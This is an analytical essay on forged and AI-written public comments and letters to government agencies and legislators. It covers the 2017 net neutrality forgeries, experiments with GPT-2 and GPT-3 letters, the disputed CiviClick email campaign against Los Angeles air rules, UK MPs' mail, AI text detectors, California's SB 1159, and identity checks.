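In June 2023 the EPA held a three-day hearing in Baton Rouge on whether Louisiana should issue its own permits for wells that store carbon dioxide underground. Dozens of people spoke in favour, and many followed a similar script. They said how long their families had lived in Louisiana, why they loved it and how much it depended on oil and gas, then warned that jobs could leave if the state didn't get the authority. According to Webb, they had help from Energy Citizens, which the American Petroleum Institute funds. The group has helped hundreds of people write and rehearse comments to government agencies.

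The speakers in Baton Rouge were real people who turned up in person, which takes far more effort than clicking on a form, and nobody forged anything. Some said they were Energy Citizens supporters, so the organiser's role wasn't completely hidden. Environmental groups called it astroturfing, but Balla told Webb that if the speakers believed what they said, it was "mass mobilization". Environmental groups also mobilise supporters, and one of their lawyers told Webb that she objected to misleading claims, not to organised comments.

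The scripted comments contained little that the EPA was legally obliged to answer. Jane Patton of the Center for International Environmental Law argued that they were still useful to officials who already favoured the industry, because the EPA could cite them as public support. Patton's organisation opposes the industry, and she didn't offer evidence that the comments affected the EPA's decision. Local opposition to carbon storage projects has grown across Louisiana since the hearing.

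Better evidence that officials use comments in this way comes from the other side of politics. In 2015 Gina McCarthy, the EPA's administrator under Obama, defended a rule on protecting rivers and wetlands by telling a Republican Senate that the agency had received over a million comments and that 87.1 per cent supported the rule. About 90 per cent of the comments came from mass campaigns, mostly organised by environmental groups. Balla thinks the administration had already decided what to do and the comments gave it political cover.

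Public comments can provide useful political cover even if they never change an official's mind. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed a Do Not Call list, its staff expected the telemarketing industry's allies in Congress to block it. Thousands of people wrote in support, and officials told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" those members. Congress passed a law backing the rule the following year. This account relies on the officials' own recollection, and blocking telemarketers was popular anyway.

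Neither statistical study could detect this kind of effect well. If comments help an agency finalise a rule it already wanted, the rule may barely change between draft and final version. Judge-Lord would count that as a success for the rule's supporters, but studied only finalised rules. Finding out whether comments save rules would require comparing finalised rules with abandoned ones.

Forged comments also work best as cover for a decision. An official who wants to quote a large number of comments doesn't need them to contain good arguments, and has little reason to ask where they came from. By the time an investigator finds out they were forged, the decision may be several years old.

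### What applies to legislators

A legislator, unlike an agency, may lawfully vote for a bill simply because most of the letters supported it. A large number of forged letters could therefore influence a legislator directly, even though forged comments, however many, have almost no legal value in an agency's proceedings.

For the same reason, the research on agencies is poor evidence that letters to legislators fail. EPA officials have to write rules that will survive in court, which limits how far they can follow public opinion. The state legislators in Bergan's experiments did not have this constraint, and a few emails or calls seem to have changed some of their votes. The finding that larger campaigns did no better may be more relevant to legislators, since Bergan also saw no clear benefit from more than 22 calls, although legislators probably stop responding to extra messages for different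 reasons than agencies do.

The forgers of 2017 also targeted legislators. Spread evenly, the half a million forged letters to Congress would have come to more than 900 per member, enough to make net neutrality one of the main issues in a weekly mail report. Nobody seems to have studied whether they affected any member's position. Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media had worked on more than 100 other campaigns. According to Law & Crime, these had produced over 3.5 million digital signatures for letters and petitions to legislators and other officials. James's office didn't say how many of those were fake.

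Forged letters to Congress are harder for outsiders to detect than forged comments. The FCC published its comments, so Pew could download them all and count duplicates, and relatives could find a dead man's name among them. Constituents' letters to Congress are private, and each office sees only its own. A contractor could send letters under the same 900 names to every relevant committee without anyone comparing the lists.

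Congressional offices usually write back, which gives them a protection the FCC lacked. A person who gets a reply to a letter they never sent may complain. This works only if the reply reaches the real person, and a forger can prevent that by supplying a false email address.

The offices' address checks would have stopped many of the comments with foreign addresses, and perhaps those from the student's invented people, but not those that used LCX's list of real Americans. Reused text was the most visible weakness of the 2017 forgeries and is the one AI removes most easily. Forgers still need names, but in 2017 a stolen database supplied 1.4 million of them.

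## AI-written letters in tests and in real campaigns

Experiments in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, found that people mostly couldn't tell AI-written messages from human ones. The use of AI in real campaigns is harder to establish. In several American cases since 2025, people have denied sending messages that carried their names, but nobody has shown that AI wrote them. In Britain, staff who handle MPs' mail think much of it comes from real constituents who used a chatbot.

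### A thousand comments on Medicaid

In 2019 Idaho asked for federal approval to change its Medicaid programme, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, and the federal government invited comments online. Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, wrote a program to submit comments automatically. According to Input, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the comments. Weiss says in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that he submitted 1,001 comments, stopped when they made up more than half the total, and then formally withdrew them.

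Weiss's comments varied in style and argument, unlike the forged net neutrality comments of 2017, which reused the same few texts. Some warned of red tape, others called the proposal immoral, and a few described family experiences that the program had invented. According to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020), the total number of comments reached 1,810, about 55 per cent of them from Weiss. The website eventually blocked one of the internet addresses he was using but kept accepting comments from the others.

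Weiss also asked volunteers to sort a sample of comments into human and machine-written ones. They did no better than random guessing, although they knew that some of the comments were fake. The officials in charge of the Medicaid proposal didn't take this test, so it doesn't show whether they would have become suspicious on their own. Officials can also look at when and from where comments arrive, and the one obstacle Weiss met involved that information rather than the text.

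He told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that he wanted federal agencies to understand how easily someone could manipulate their comment process. Varied comments may burden an agency more than copies do. A thousand of them might contain thirty arguments that the agency has to answer, and someone has to read them all to find those arguments.

### Thirty-two thousand emails to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a much larger test on legislators in 2020. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on each of six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and asked it for new ones, with instructions as simple as "write a right-wing letter on gun control". A program then sent 32,398 emails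 to more than 7,000 state legislators, alternating between the students' letters and GPT-3's. Each legislator received four or five.

Legislators replied to 17.3 per cent of the students' emails and 15.4 per cent of GPT-3's. Kreps and Kriner concluded in their Brookings commentary that legislators found the AI-written letters almost as credible as the human ones. With about 16,000 emails of each kind, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.8 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain this 1.9-point gap. But a loss of about two replies per hundred emails would hardly matter to someone sending forged letters.

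The gap in reply rates varied by issue. On gun control and health care the two rates were virtually identical, and on education GPT-3 did slightly better, though that could easily be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for GPT-3's letters was about 4 percentage points lower. If the researchers divided the emails evenly among the issues, each comparison has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the 4-point gaps are probably real, and there could be a small difference on gun control and health care.

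Some of GPT-3's letters had obvious mistakes. One began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Others were bland or repetitive, or got facts wrong. The model also had trouble sticking to one side of an argument, especially in right-wing letters about gun control. Yet gun control was one of the issues on which AI letters got as many replies as human ones. Either the mistakes were rare or the people replying didn't read closely enough for the mistakes to matter.

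Kreps and Kriner advised offices to look for such errors and to be wary of letters that mention nothing specific about the district. This advice is less useful now. They expected the errors to become less common as models improved, and current chatbots rarely confuse a father with a mother. A forger with a list of addresses can also ask a chatbot to mention the local hospital or a closed bridge.

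### What a reply shows

Equal reply rates don't prove that legislators believed the letters. An aide who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a machine wrote a letter may still answer it, because ignoring a real voter is worse than wasting five minutes on a fake one. Legislators also left more than four fifths of the students' letters unanswered, so the lack of a reply doesn't show that they thought a letter was fake.

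An aide who sends a standard reply on gun control only has to notice that a letter is about guns. But some state legislators have no staff, and some replies were clearly personal. One of GPT-3's letters claimed to come from a 15-year-old girl whose friend had become pregnant. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that some legislators responded intimately to the AI. Those legislators presumably thought they were writing to a person.

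The experiment also can't show whether the letters affected any legislator's position, because Kreps and Kriner counted replies, whereas Bergan counted votes in New Hampshire and Michigan. A legislator can reply to a letter and then forget it, or remember a constituent's complaint without replying.

All the emails, including the students', count as forgeries here because none came from a constituent who had chosen to write. The experiment compared two ways of writing them, and it suggests that someone running a fake campaign no longer needs to pay writers. The results are less relevant to honest constituents who use chatbots, because an office should reply to their letters.

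A real campaign would also look different to the office receiving it. Four or five emails on six subjects attract no attention, but three hundred on one bill in a week might lead an aide to check some of the names. Few aides in 2020 had reason to suspect that a machine could write a plausible letter, but today they do, and they may suspect genuine letters too. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study such indirect effects, including what happens when people know that AI may have drafted a message.

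### Emails against clean air rules in Los Angeles

The best documented recent campaign concerned gas heaters. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years preparing two rules to encourage manufacturers to sell electric heat pumps instead of gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have required electric models to make up 30 per cent of sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036, and charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated the rules would save about 2,500 lives. In June 2025 its board rejected them by 7 votes to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten comments.

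Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick through the agency's records. The company calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, agrees that the campaign produced more than 20,000 messages. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for hiring the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. Klink didn't answer questions about who paid, so the gas industry's role in funding the emails is an inference.

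The agency's records and its own check also show that at least three people knew nothing of emails sent in their names. The evidence is weaker for each of the critics' further claims: that many of the emails were forged, that AI wrote them, and that they defeated the rules.

Clevinger says CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from its "database of advocates". If so, about 4 per cent of them sent an email. In the People's Vote experiment in Britain, 3.4 per cent of supporters wrote to their MP after the campaign asked them to. They were committed supporters of a famous cause, so 4 per cent seems high for rules on water heaters. But Klink described two rounds of outreach, and anyone who responded to both would count twice.

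Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that Klink also said CiviClick had guaranteed its results and reached its targets early. A company that promises a fixed number of messages has a reason to cut corners if too few people respond. Contractors in the net neutrality campaign did so, but the incentive alone doesn't show that CiviClick did too.

### Five answers from 172 people

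Some of the emails looked odd to the agency's staff. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Neither oddity proves forgery, because a real person can send a drafted email without reading it, and an advocacy platform may send many people's messages from one address.

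The staff therefore contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Only five answered. Two said yes, and three said they had no knowledge of the emails.

Five answers, three of them denials, are far too few to show that 60 per cent of the 20,000 emails were forgeries. If the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who would deny writing runs from about 15 to 95 per cent, or from roughly 3,000 emails to 19,000. Three or more denials in five answers would happen about once in 40 tries if the true share were 15 per cent, and three or fewer would happen about as often if it were 95 per cent.

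That range assumes that the people who answered are like those who didn't, and there is no reason to expect this. The table shows how the same five answers could come from very different sets of 172 emails.

| Forged emails among the 172 | People who answered and denied writing | People who answered and confirmed writing |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (10 per cent) | 3 of 17 (18 per cent) | 2 of 155 (1 per cent) |
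| 86 (50 per cent) | 3 of 86 (3 per cent) | 2 of 86 (2 per cent) |
| 155 (90 per cent) | 3 of 155 (2 per cent) | 2 of 17 (12 per cent) |

The first row would make sense if people who learned that somebody had used their name got angry and replied, while genuine senders ignored a dull question from an air agency. The last row would make sense if the forged emails carried false contact details, so that most victims never got the agency's question. A denial can also be an honest mistake, since people forget clicking on forms. The agency's spokeswoman correctly said that the answers didn't allow a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

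The three denials still matter, because a campaign that had asked everyone's permission should produce hardly any. If only 1 per cent of senders would deny writing, the chance of getting three denials in five answers would be about 1 in 100,000. Forgetfulness and anger could raise that chance a good deal, but three denials are reason enough to investigate.

### Whether AI wrote them

The first reports suggested that CiviClick had used AI in the campaign. Its website advertises "artificial intelligence message assistance", which lets clients send customised letters instead of identical ones. The company did not respond to the newspaper's questions before publication. Clevinger has since told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the company offers AI tools to clients but did not use them in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Takemura that he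 was "highly skeptical" of the denial.

Later accounts have been less careful about whether AI wrote the emails. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) says that an "AI-powered advocacy platform" generated the comments. The company does advertise itself that way, but many readers will take this to mean that AI wrote the emails. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped" generate them.

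Comparing the text of the emails would help show how they were written. If most of them share a few texts, CiviClick probably ran an ordinary form-letter campaign. If nearly all have different wording, either thousands of people wrote their own emails about water heaters or software varied the text. Pew compared the text of 21.7 million net neutrality comments in 2017, so comparing 20,000 emails would be easy.

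The three people who denied writing say somebody used their names without permission, and a copied letter would have misrepresented them just as much as an AI-written one. AI matters more for how easily the agency could have noticed an organized campaign, since twenty thousand differently worded emails would look like spontaneous opposition.

### Whether the emails changed the vote

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. While promoting the campaign, Klink said that CiviClick's platform "made the ultimate difference". After reporters began asking questions, he called the emails part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments, almost 100 business and community groups, and a Democratic candidate for governor had also opposed the rules. Neither of Klink's statements is impartial, because the first appeared in a sponsored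 article and the second was a response to criticism.

The larger campaign against the rules was real, though. Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had urged mayors and other officials to write, testify and pass local resolutions, and had spread misleading information about the rules. In the weeks before the vote, the Trump administration's chief prosecutor in Los Angeles warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The board had reason to take the threat seriously, since a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. About 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online. Many of the opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and of upgrading their homes.

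The rules would have passed 7 to 5 if two members had changed sides. Emails might have swayed two people, but so might a threatened lawsuit or a resolution from a member's own city council. The board makes rules like an agency, but some of its members are local politicians who answer to voters, so a large number of emails could matter more to them than to officials at the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Even if every email was genuine and came from a different person, the senders were about one in every 850 residents, so their emails could show the board that some people objected strongly, but not what most of the region wanted.

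Environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud, and state lawmakers also wrote to Bonta. No formal investigation had begun by March 2026, and no findings appear to have come out since. An investigator with legal powers could demand CiviClick's records of what each person saw and clicked, and would learn far more about consent from them than from emailing the named senders again. New York's attorney general used internal documents to expose the net neutrality forgeries, but took more than three years. The air board has sent the rules back to a committee without setting a date to reconsider them.

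### Denials in other campaigns

A second dispute over air rules involved Speak4, another advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. Sierra Club (2026) says that the Common Sense Coalition, a group backed by the Bay Area Council, used Speak4 to send emails to board members of the Bay Area's air agency. The council represents businesses in the San Francisco area, including Chevron and other oil companies. The San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’* reports that residents denied sending the emails, and Takemura puts the number of residents who denied it at ten.

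Those ten people were real and said they hadn't agreed to write. Nobody can estimate what share of the emails they represent without knowing how many people reporters contacted. Ten denials would be damning if reporters had contacted only twelve people, but might reflect careless record-keeping or poor memories if they had contacted two thousand. As in Los Angeles, nobody has shown that AI wrote the messages. Campaigners have asked Bonta and three local district attorneys to investigate.

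According to Takemura, E&E News reported in 2025 that two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a proposed gas pipeline, which they took to be from constituents. They then learned that those people hadn't sent the emails and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had helped to produce the emails. The commissioners seem to have discovered the problem because their replies reached real people. This couldn't have happened with Kreps and Kriner's emails, because the senders didn't exist.

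During legislative hearings in Washington State in 2026, people could sign in online to support or oppose a tax on high incomes. Glasswings' *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* (2026) reports that organisers said they had found 37,824 opposition sign-ins from thousands of duplicated names. The post is openly hostile to the tax's opponents, and despite its title, the count doesn't show that AI was involved. A sign-in is little more than a name and a position, so a simple script could submit thousands without a language model. Some duplicates may also have come from real people who signed in for more than one hearing.

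AI may have mattered in these American cases mainly because it attracted news coverage. Each complaint is about the misuse of people's names, which was possible long before chatbots existed. But a campaign that used AI well might have attracted no complaints, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common AI-written forgeries are.

### The mail that British MPs receive

Britain has more reports of AI in legislators' mail, and they describe a different problem, the extra work it creates for staff. Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker for a Labour MP, told the Guardian in November 2026 that about half the emails her office receives involve some form of AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). She said such emails began as a trickle in 2024 and made requests more complicated and slower to handle.

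Her estimate has been widely repeated. It appears in foreign summaries of the Guardian's article, and Davey (2026), who worked in an MP's office for 18 months, cites "one staffer" with the same figure in *The Slop Gap*. These probably all come from one experienced person's impression of one inbox. Wickens can't see who used a chatbot and has to judge by style, so she may miss well-edited AI letters and wrongly suspect people who write formally. "Some form of AI" could also cover anything from a letter a chatbot wrote to one it only checked for spelling.

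Most of these senders are probably real people who chose to write. Caseworkers mainly deal with people who want help with a problem, such as a benefit payment or a school place, and who must give their real details to get it. Their messages are AI-assisted in the sense used here, and some senders might not have been able to write without that help. These emails are evidence that constituents now use chatbots to contact MPs, but much weaker evidence about letters on bills, which people can send without expecting anything in return.

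Davey is more concerned with campaign mail. In her office, staff spent hours answering emails that each took constituents less than a minute to send. She attributes the volume to AI, but the emails she describes are click-to-send forms and copied text, which campaigns were using long before ChatGPT. AI may have increased the volume, but her account doesn't show by how much.

### Counting the growth

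In the 2026 survey of MPs' staff, they estimated that they received twice as many emails as a year earlier, according to Davey. The survey had a record 627 responses (PoliticsHome, *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs*), but staff who are struggling may be more likely to fill it in. The GMB union, which represents some of the staff and has an interest in getting its members more help, says that caseloads in some offices have at least doubled, according to a Chinese summary of the Guardian's article (凤凰网, *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构*, 2026).

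Other evidence suggests slower growth with several causes. Lilly, in *Casework Crisis*, found that nobody collects reliable figures on MPs' caseloads, because Parliament treats each MP's office like a separate small business. Wickens told her that an office she worked in during the late 2010s might get 1,000 emails a month and that her present one can get twice as many, a doubling over several years rather than one. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, opened about 40 new cases a month in 2017 and now opens 150, but he traces the change to the pandemic. Lilly also blames failing public services, which leave people with nobody else to ask. Chatbots may have worsened a trend that began before them.

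Government records don't yet show a surge in mail, though one might be expected to appear there because MPs often pass constituents' problems on to ministers. *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* (Watts, 2026) reports that MPs and peers sent the government 206,515 pieces of correspondence in 2023 and 181,927 in 2025, a fall of about 12 per cent. Watts thinks AI could still push the number up. These figures are the only actual count available, but they don't disprove the staff's reports. They leave out most campaign emails, which an MP's office can answer without asking a minister, and a general election in 2024 replaced many of the MPs who had been writing.

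Local councils report something similar to MPs' staff. Newport City Council in Wales has seen a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing" (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). An organisation of local government lawyers says that most complaints are now ten times as long as before, and that the longest it knows of was about 200 pages.

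The broadest survey of such reports is by Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They searched 12 countries for public services that had received a surge of requests, and kept only cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. Of the 2,288 services considered, 84 qualified, including consultations on local development plans in Britain. In nearly all of them, people seemed to be using a language model to write the text and doing the rest by hand. Submissions became longer or more complicated in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent.

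Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the surges. Some began before ChatGPT, and officials who have read about AI may be quick to blame it. The selection could also miss cases, because officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a short form. Most of the cases concern services such as courts and benefits, where a successful application is worth money. People who write about an AI bill get no such reward, so legislators may see less of an increase than courts do.

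The researchers judged the strain on most services to be moderate so far, but some officials have taken blunt measures against it. In Germany and Japan, officials dismissed responses to public consultations in batches, and in Japan they also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. Such measures can also discard the views of real people.

### What American offices have reported

Evidence from American legislators is even more limited. The North Carolina commissioners and the Washington sign-ins are individual incidents, and neither involved a confirmed AI-written letter. No congressional office appears to have published a count of AI-assisted or forged mail. Senior staff described their mail to researchers in detail in 2016 and 2017, before people could use chatbots to write letters.

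Many offices should have databases of constituents' emails that go back to before ChatGPT's release. They could compare the average length of emails before and after the release, and the share that duplicate another email word for word. If constituents or campaigns had switched to chatbots, emails should have become longer and exact copies rarer, though staff still couldn't tell which letters AI had written. To look for forgery, an office could phone a few hundred randomly chosen senders and ask whether they had written. If 100 answered and ten denied it, the true rate among people willing to answer would probably be between 5 and 18 per cent, a much narrower range than the Los Angeles air agency could get from its five replies.

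## What could keep the channel informative

Officials can still check whether real constituents sent their mail, though this costs money and means some loss of privacy. Finding out how strongly each writer cares is harder, because a letter was evidence of that only when writing it took effort. Several measures that governments have tried address only whether AI wrote the text or how quickly staff can process it, so they don't help with either problem.

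### AI text detectors

A detector is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. The first ones were poor. OpenAI's, released in January 2023, caught only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing, and the company withdrew it within six months. The best commercial detectors are now much better. In a 2025 paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four detectors and found that one, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind, even on very short passages.

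Weaker detectors can be unfair to people writing in a second language. In a 2023 paper, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran essays by non-native English speakers through seven detectors, which on average wrongly flagged 61 per cent of them as AI-written. Those detectors are out of date, but an office that bought a cheap one could still ignore letters that constituents wrote themselves.

Even a fairly accurate detector is unreliable when few letters are AI-written. Suppose an office gets 1,000 letters, 50 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the AI-written letters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It will flag about 48 AI-written letters and 19 human ones, so more than a quarter of the people it flags wrote their own letters. This problem shrinks as more people use chatbots. If AI wrote 500 of the 1,000 letters, the detector would flag 475 of those and only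 10 human ones.

But a flag still doesn't show whether the sender is real. Suppose 20 of the 500 AI-written letters are forged and constituents chose to send the other 480. The detector flags 19 of the forgeries, along with 456 AI-assisted letters and the 10 human ones. An office that threw away everything flagged would ignore 466 constituents to get rid of 19 forgeries. A perfect detector would be no better, because the office would ignore 480 constituents to get rid of 20 forgeries. The detector would also miss any forger who copied a form letter written by a person.

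Detectors provide a little information about effort, since an unflagged letter probably took longer to write. An office could give extra weight to unflagged letters without discarding the rest. That would still penalise people who need help with writing, and it would give senders a new reason to disguise AI text.

### California's SB 1159

California has passed a law, SB 1159, against AI impersonation of the public. Its author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, is the former mayor who asked how he could know what matters to people once taking part requires no effort. Nobody voted against the bill in either chamber's final vote, and Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reprints the text, most California bills take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. SB 1159 has no urgency clause and sets no other date, so it should take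 effect on 1 January 2027.

The law excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the definition of "person" in seven state laws on matters such as public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. A program acting on its own therefore has no right to request records or comment on a rule. This may change little in practice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill for legislators, pointed out that no government agency was treating AI as a person.

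The more useful part is a separate ban on knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being contacted a government agency. California already banned bots that deceive people in order to sell something or influence an election, but that law didn't mention comments to agencies. The new ban applies whether the supposed writer is invented or is a real person who never agreed to write. But it sets no penalty, doesn't say who should enforce it, and applies only to forgers who use AI. Most of the 2017 forgers could have done the same work without breaking it, and CiviClick's campaign against the Los Angeles air rules wouldn't have broken it either, if the company is right that it used no AI there.

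SB 1159 explicitly protects people who use AI for their own contact with government, including through assistive technology for disabilities, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A nurse who asks a chatbot to help with one comment is clearly safe, but a reporter who uses AI to send the same records request to all 58 California counties may not be, because few people do that without help. The protection covers only natural persons, so an advocacy group that uses AI for its own comments can't rely on it, although the law doesn't forbid the group from using AI this way.

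Legislators did not always distinguish AI-assisted messages from forged ones when they argued for the law. The law's findings list AI-generated planning objections in Britain among the threats. The committee's example is Objector, a service that scans a planning application, ranks the grounds for objecting and writes a letter or speech for the user. A couple in Kent built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a nearby building into a mosque. Objector may create a lot of work for councils, but its customers are real people who chose to object. Under SB 1159, a Californian could use it to send an ordinary number of objections.

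### Whether the law covers letters to legislators

It is unclear whether the ban on impersonation covers mail to state legislators. The ban covers contact with "a governmental agency", which the section doesn't define, and most people wouldn't call a legislator's office an agency. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the ban as covering all forms of participation in government. The law also uses "governmental agencies" in its rules on requests for the legislature's own records, where the phrase almost certainly means legislative bodies. The new definition of "person" doesn't settle the matter, because none of the seven laws governs letters about bills. SB 1159 doesn't mention Congress, so it probably doesn't protect a US House member from forged mail.

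The detection tools in the law won't help with letters either. SB 1159 lets agencies use tools that meet the standards of the state's AI Transparency Act, which requires the largest AI developers to offer a free way to check whether their own systems made something. According to the committee, those tools cover audio, images and video. They can't check an email, though they might expose a fake speaker at an online hearing, which was one of Cabaldon's concerns.

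Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy objected that officials would decide which comments came from humans without any clear criteria. To decide accurately, they would probably have to invade commenters' privacy. California's open meetings law for local government lets people comment under an alias or without giving a name or address. The First Amendment Coalition feared that officials would interrogate people who asked for records, and that an agency could avoid an awkward request by declaring that it came from an AI. Both groups said that agencies already had ways to deal with excessive requests.

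They wrote before the committee added the protection for people's own use of AI, which answers part of their complaint. The final law still has no procedure for deciding whether a sender is human and no appeal for someone an agency wrongly calls a machine. An agency that wants to ignore a persistent critic could also dispute what counts as ordinary participation. Local governments, which have to answer the records requests, were among the bill's main supporters.

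SB 1159 may deter some companies from forging comments, which would make comment counts more trustworthy. But it gives officials no new way to tell who wrote to them or how much those people care. Congress does not seem to have passed anything similar. One pending bill, H.R. 67, would let federal agencies use AI to assess mass comments, but it does not address who sends them.

### Checking that the sender is real

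Identity checks are the most direct defence against forgery. Each makes a forger do something more difficult, but also asks more of honest constituents.

| Check | What a forger would need | What it asks of a constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address | A list of local residents | Very little |
| Confirmation email | A large supply of email accounts | An email account and one more click |
| Code sent by post | Access to residents' letterboxes | A fixed address and a few days' wait |
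| Verified account | Stolen documents, or people willing to lend their accounts | Identity documents, digital skills and a loss of anonymity |
| Proof of personhood | People willing to sell or lend their credentials | Enrolment, sometimes with a scan of the eye or face |

Most offices already check addresses, but the forgers of 2017 had a stolen database with more than a million of them. A confirmation email is cheap, but the forger usually supplies the email address and can click the link. A code mailed to the home is much harder to intercept, because the office can take the address from the electoral roll instead of from the message. But mailing a code for every letter would cost more than most offices could afford, and the code would arrive too late if the vote was the next day.

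Proof of personhood means showing that you are a distinct human being without revealing who you are. An organisation checks a person once, for example by looking at a passport or scanning an iris, and issues a digital credential. When the holder writes to an office, the credential produces a code that is always the same for that office but contains no name. The office can then reject a second letter with the same code, but can't work out who sent the first. For letters to legislators, the credential would also have to show that the holder lives in the district, which narrows down who they might be.

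Such a credential would help someone who has good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee of an AI company who wants to tell a senator about a safety problem. But everyone would have to trust the organisation that issues the credentials, and people without documents might be unable to get one. A credential also can't prove that its holder cares about a bill or has read the letter. A contractor could offer people discounted films to let it use their credentials, as the broadband industry's contractors planned to do to collect comments in 2017.

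Congress has some experience with digital identity checks that exclude people. At the 2025 hearing where Noveck testified, Representative Norma Torres of California said that nearly one in three working Americans had very few digital skills. She recalled that when the Department of Veterans Affairs began requiring digital IDs instead of cards, her office had to set up its own system to get constituents a physical card. If a House office accepted only verified messages, it would hear less from constituents like these, including some who care a great deal about the issue they are writing about.

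An office can avoid much of this burden by checking a random sample of senders. Suppose it gets 600 letters about an AI bill, phones 150 of the senders, and 15 of them deny having written. If everyone answers honestly, the office can estimate that about 60 letters are forged, give or take about 25. It can subtract that estimate from the total and still have a useful count, and the other 450 senders don't have to prove anything. The office would need to call several times, because many people won't answer at first, and use phone numbers that didn't come from the letters.

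No identity check would stop a campaign that misleads real people. Build American AI recruited supporters with adverts about beating China, and those supporters could probably pass every check in the table. An office could find out what they had agreed to only by seeing what the campaign showed them or by asking them.

### Using AI to read the mail

Congressional staff already use AI to sort letters. They also use it to write speeches, hearing questions and amendments, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer and based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are in use.

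House guidance lets staff ask a chatbot to draft a reply to a constituent but forbids them to enter the constituent's information. This rule is awkward for sorting mail, because a letter often identifies its writer even after an aide removes the name, as when a nurse mentions her hospital and her years on the ward. Most of the staff whom reporters interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of the House or Senate punishing anyone for breaking them. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office is stricter. It trains its staff, bans uploads of constituents' personal information and carries out unannounced checks.

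The House's digital service has proposed a shared system that would give members a wider choice of software. Each member's constituent data now sits with one of a few approved companies, and other vendors can't use it. Under the proposal, the House would control the storage and each member would decide which software could use the data. Ken Ward, the service's director, told the subcommittee that an invitation to cosponsor a bill could then arrive with figures on which constituents support or oppose it. The move would take several years.

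Good sorting software could recover much of what offices now lose when they reduce a letter to a label such as "AI, con". It could group 300 letters by the reasons they give, and an aide could read one or two from each group. If only one person asked who would investigate an accident at an AI company after Congress had overridden New York's law, that question could have its own group. The software could also detect when fifty differently worded letters make the same four points in the same order. Offices would then regain some of the ability to recognise organised campaigns that they lost when campaigns stopped copying text. The similarity wouldn't prove that a campaign was involved, because people who agree often use the same arguments.

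Brazil's Senate has used this approach on a large scale. It invites the public to submit questions for committee hearings, and AI tools help staff to remove duplicates and group similar questions. According to Noveck, who advises New Jersey's government on AI, the Senate received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 (about 84 per hearing) and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024 (about 157 per hearing). Senators now phone the staff if their list is late, which suggests that they find the questions useful. The method would work less well for letters about how to vote, because a count of letters for and against a bill is useful only if the senders are real, whereas a good question is useful whoever wrote it.

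Noveck suggested that the House try the same thing at a few hearings, using AI to organise the questions but not to make decisions. Such a trial wouldn't need access to members' databases. For AI bills, it could bring in technical questions from people outside a committee member's district, whose letters the member's office would normally screen out.

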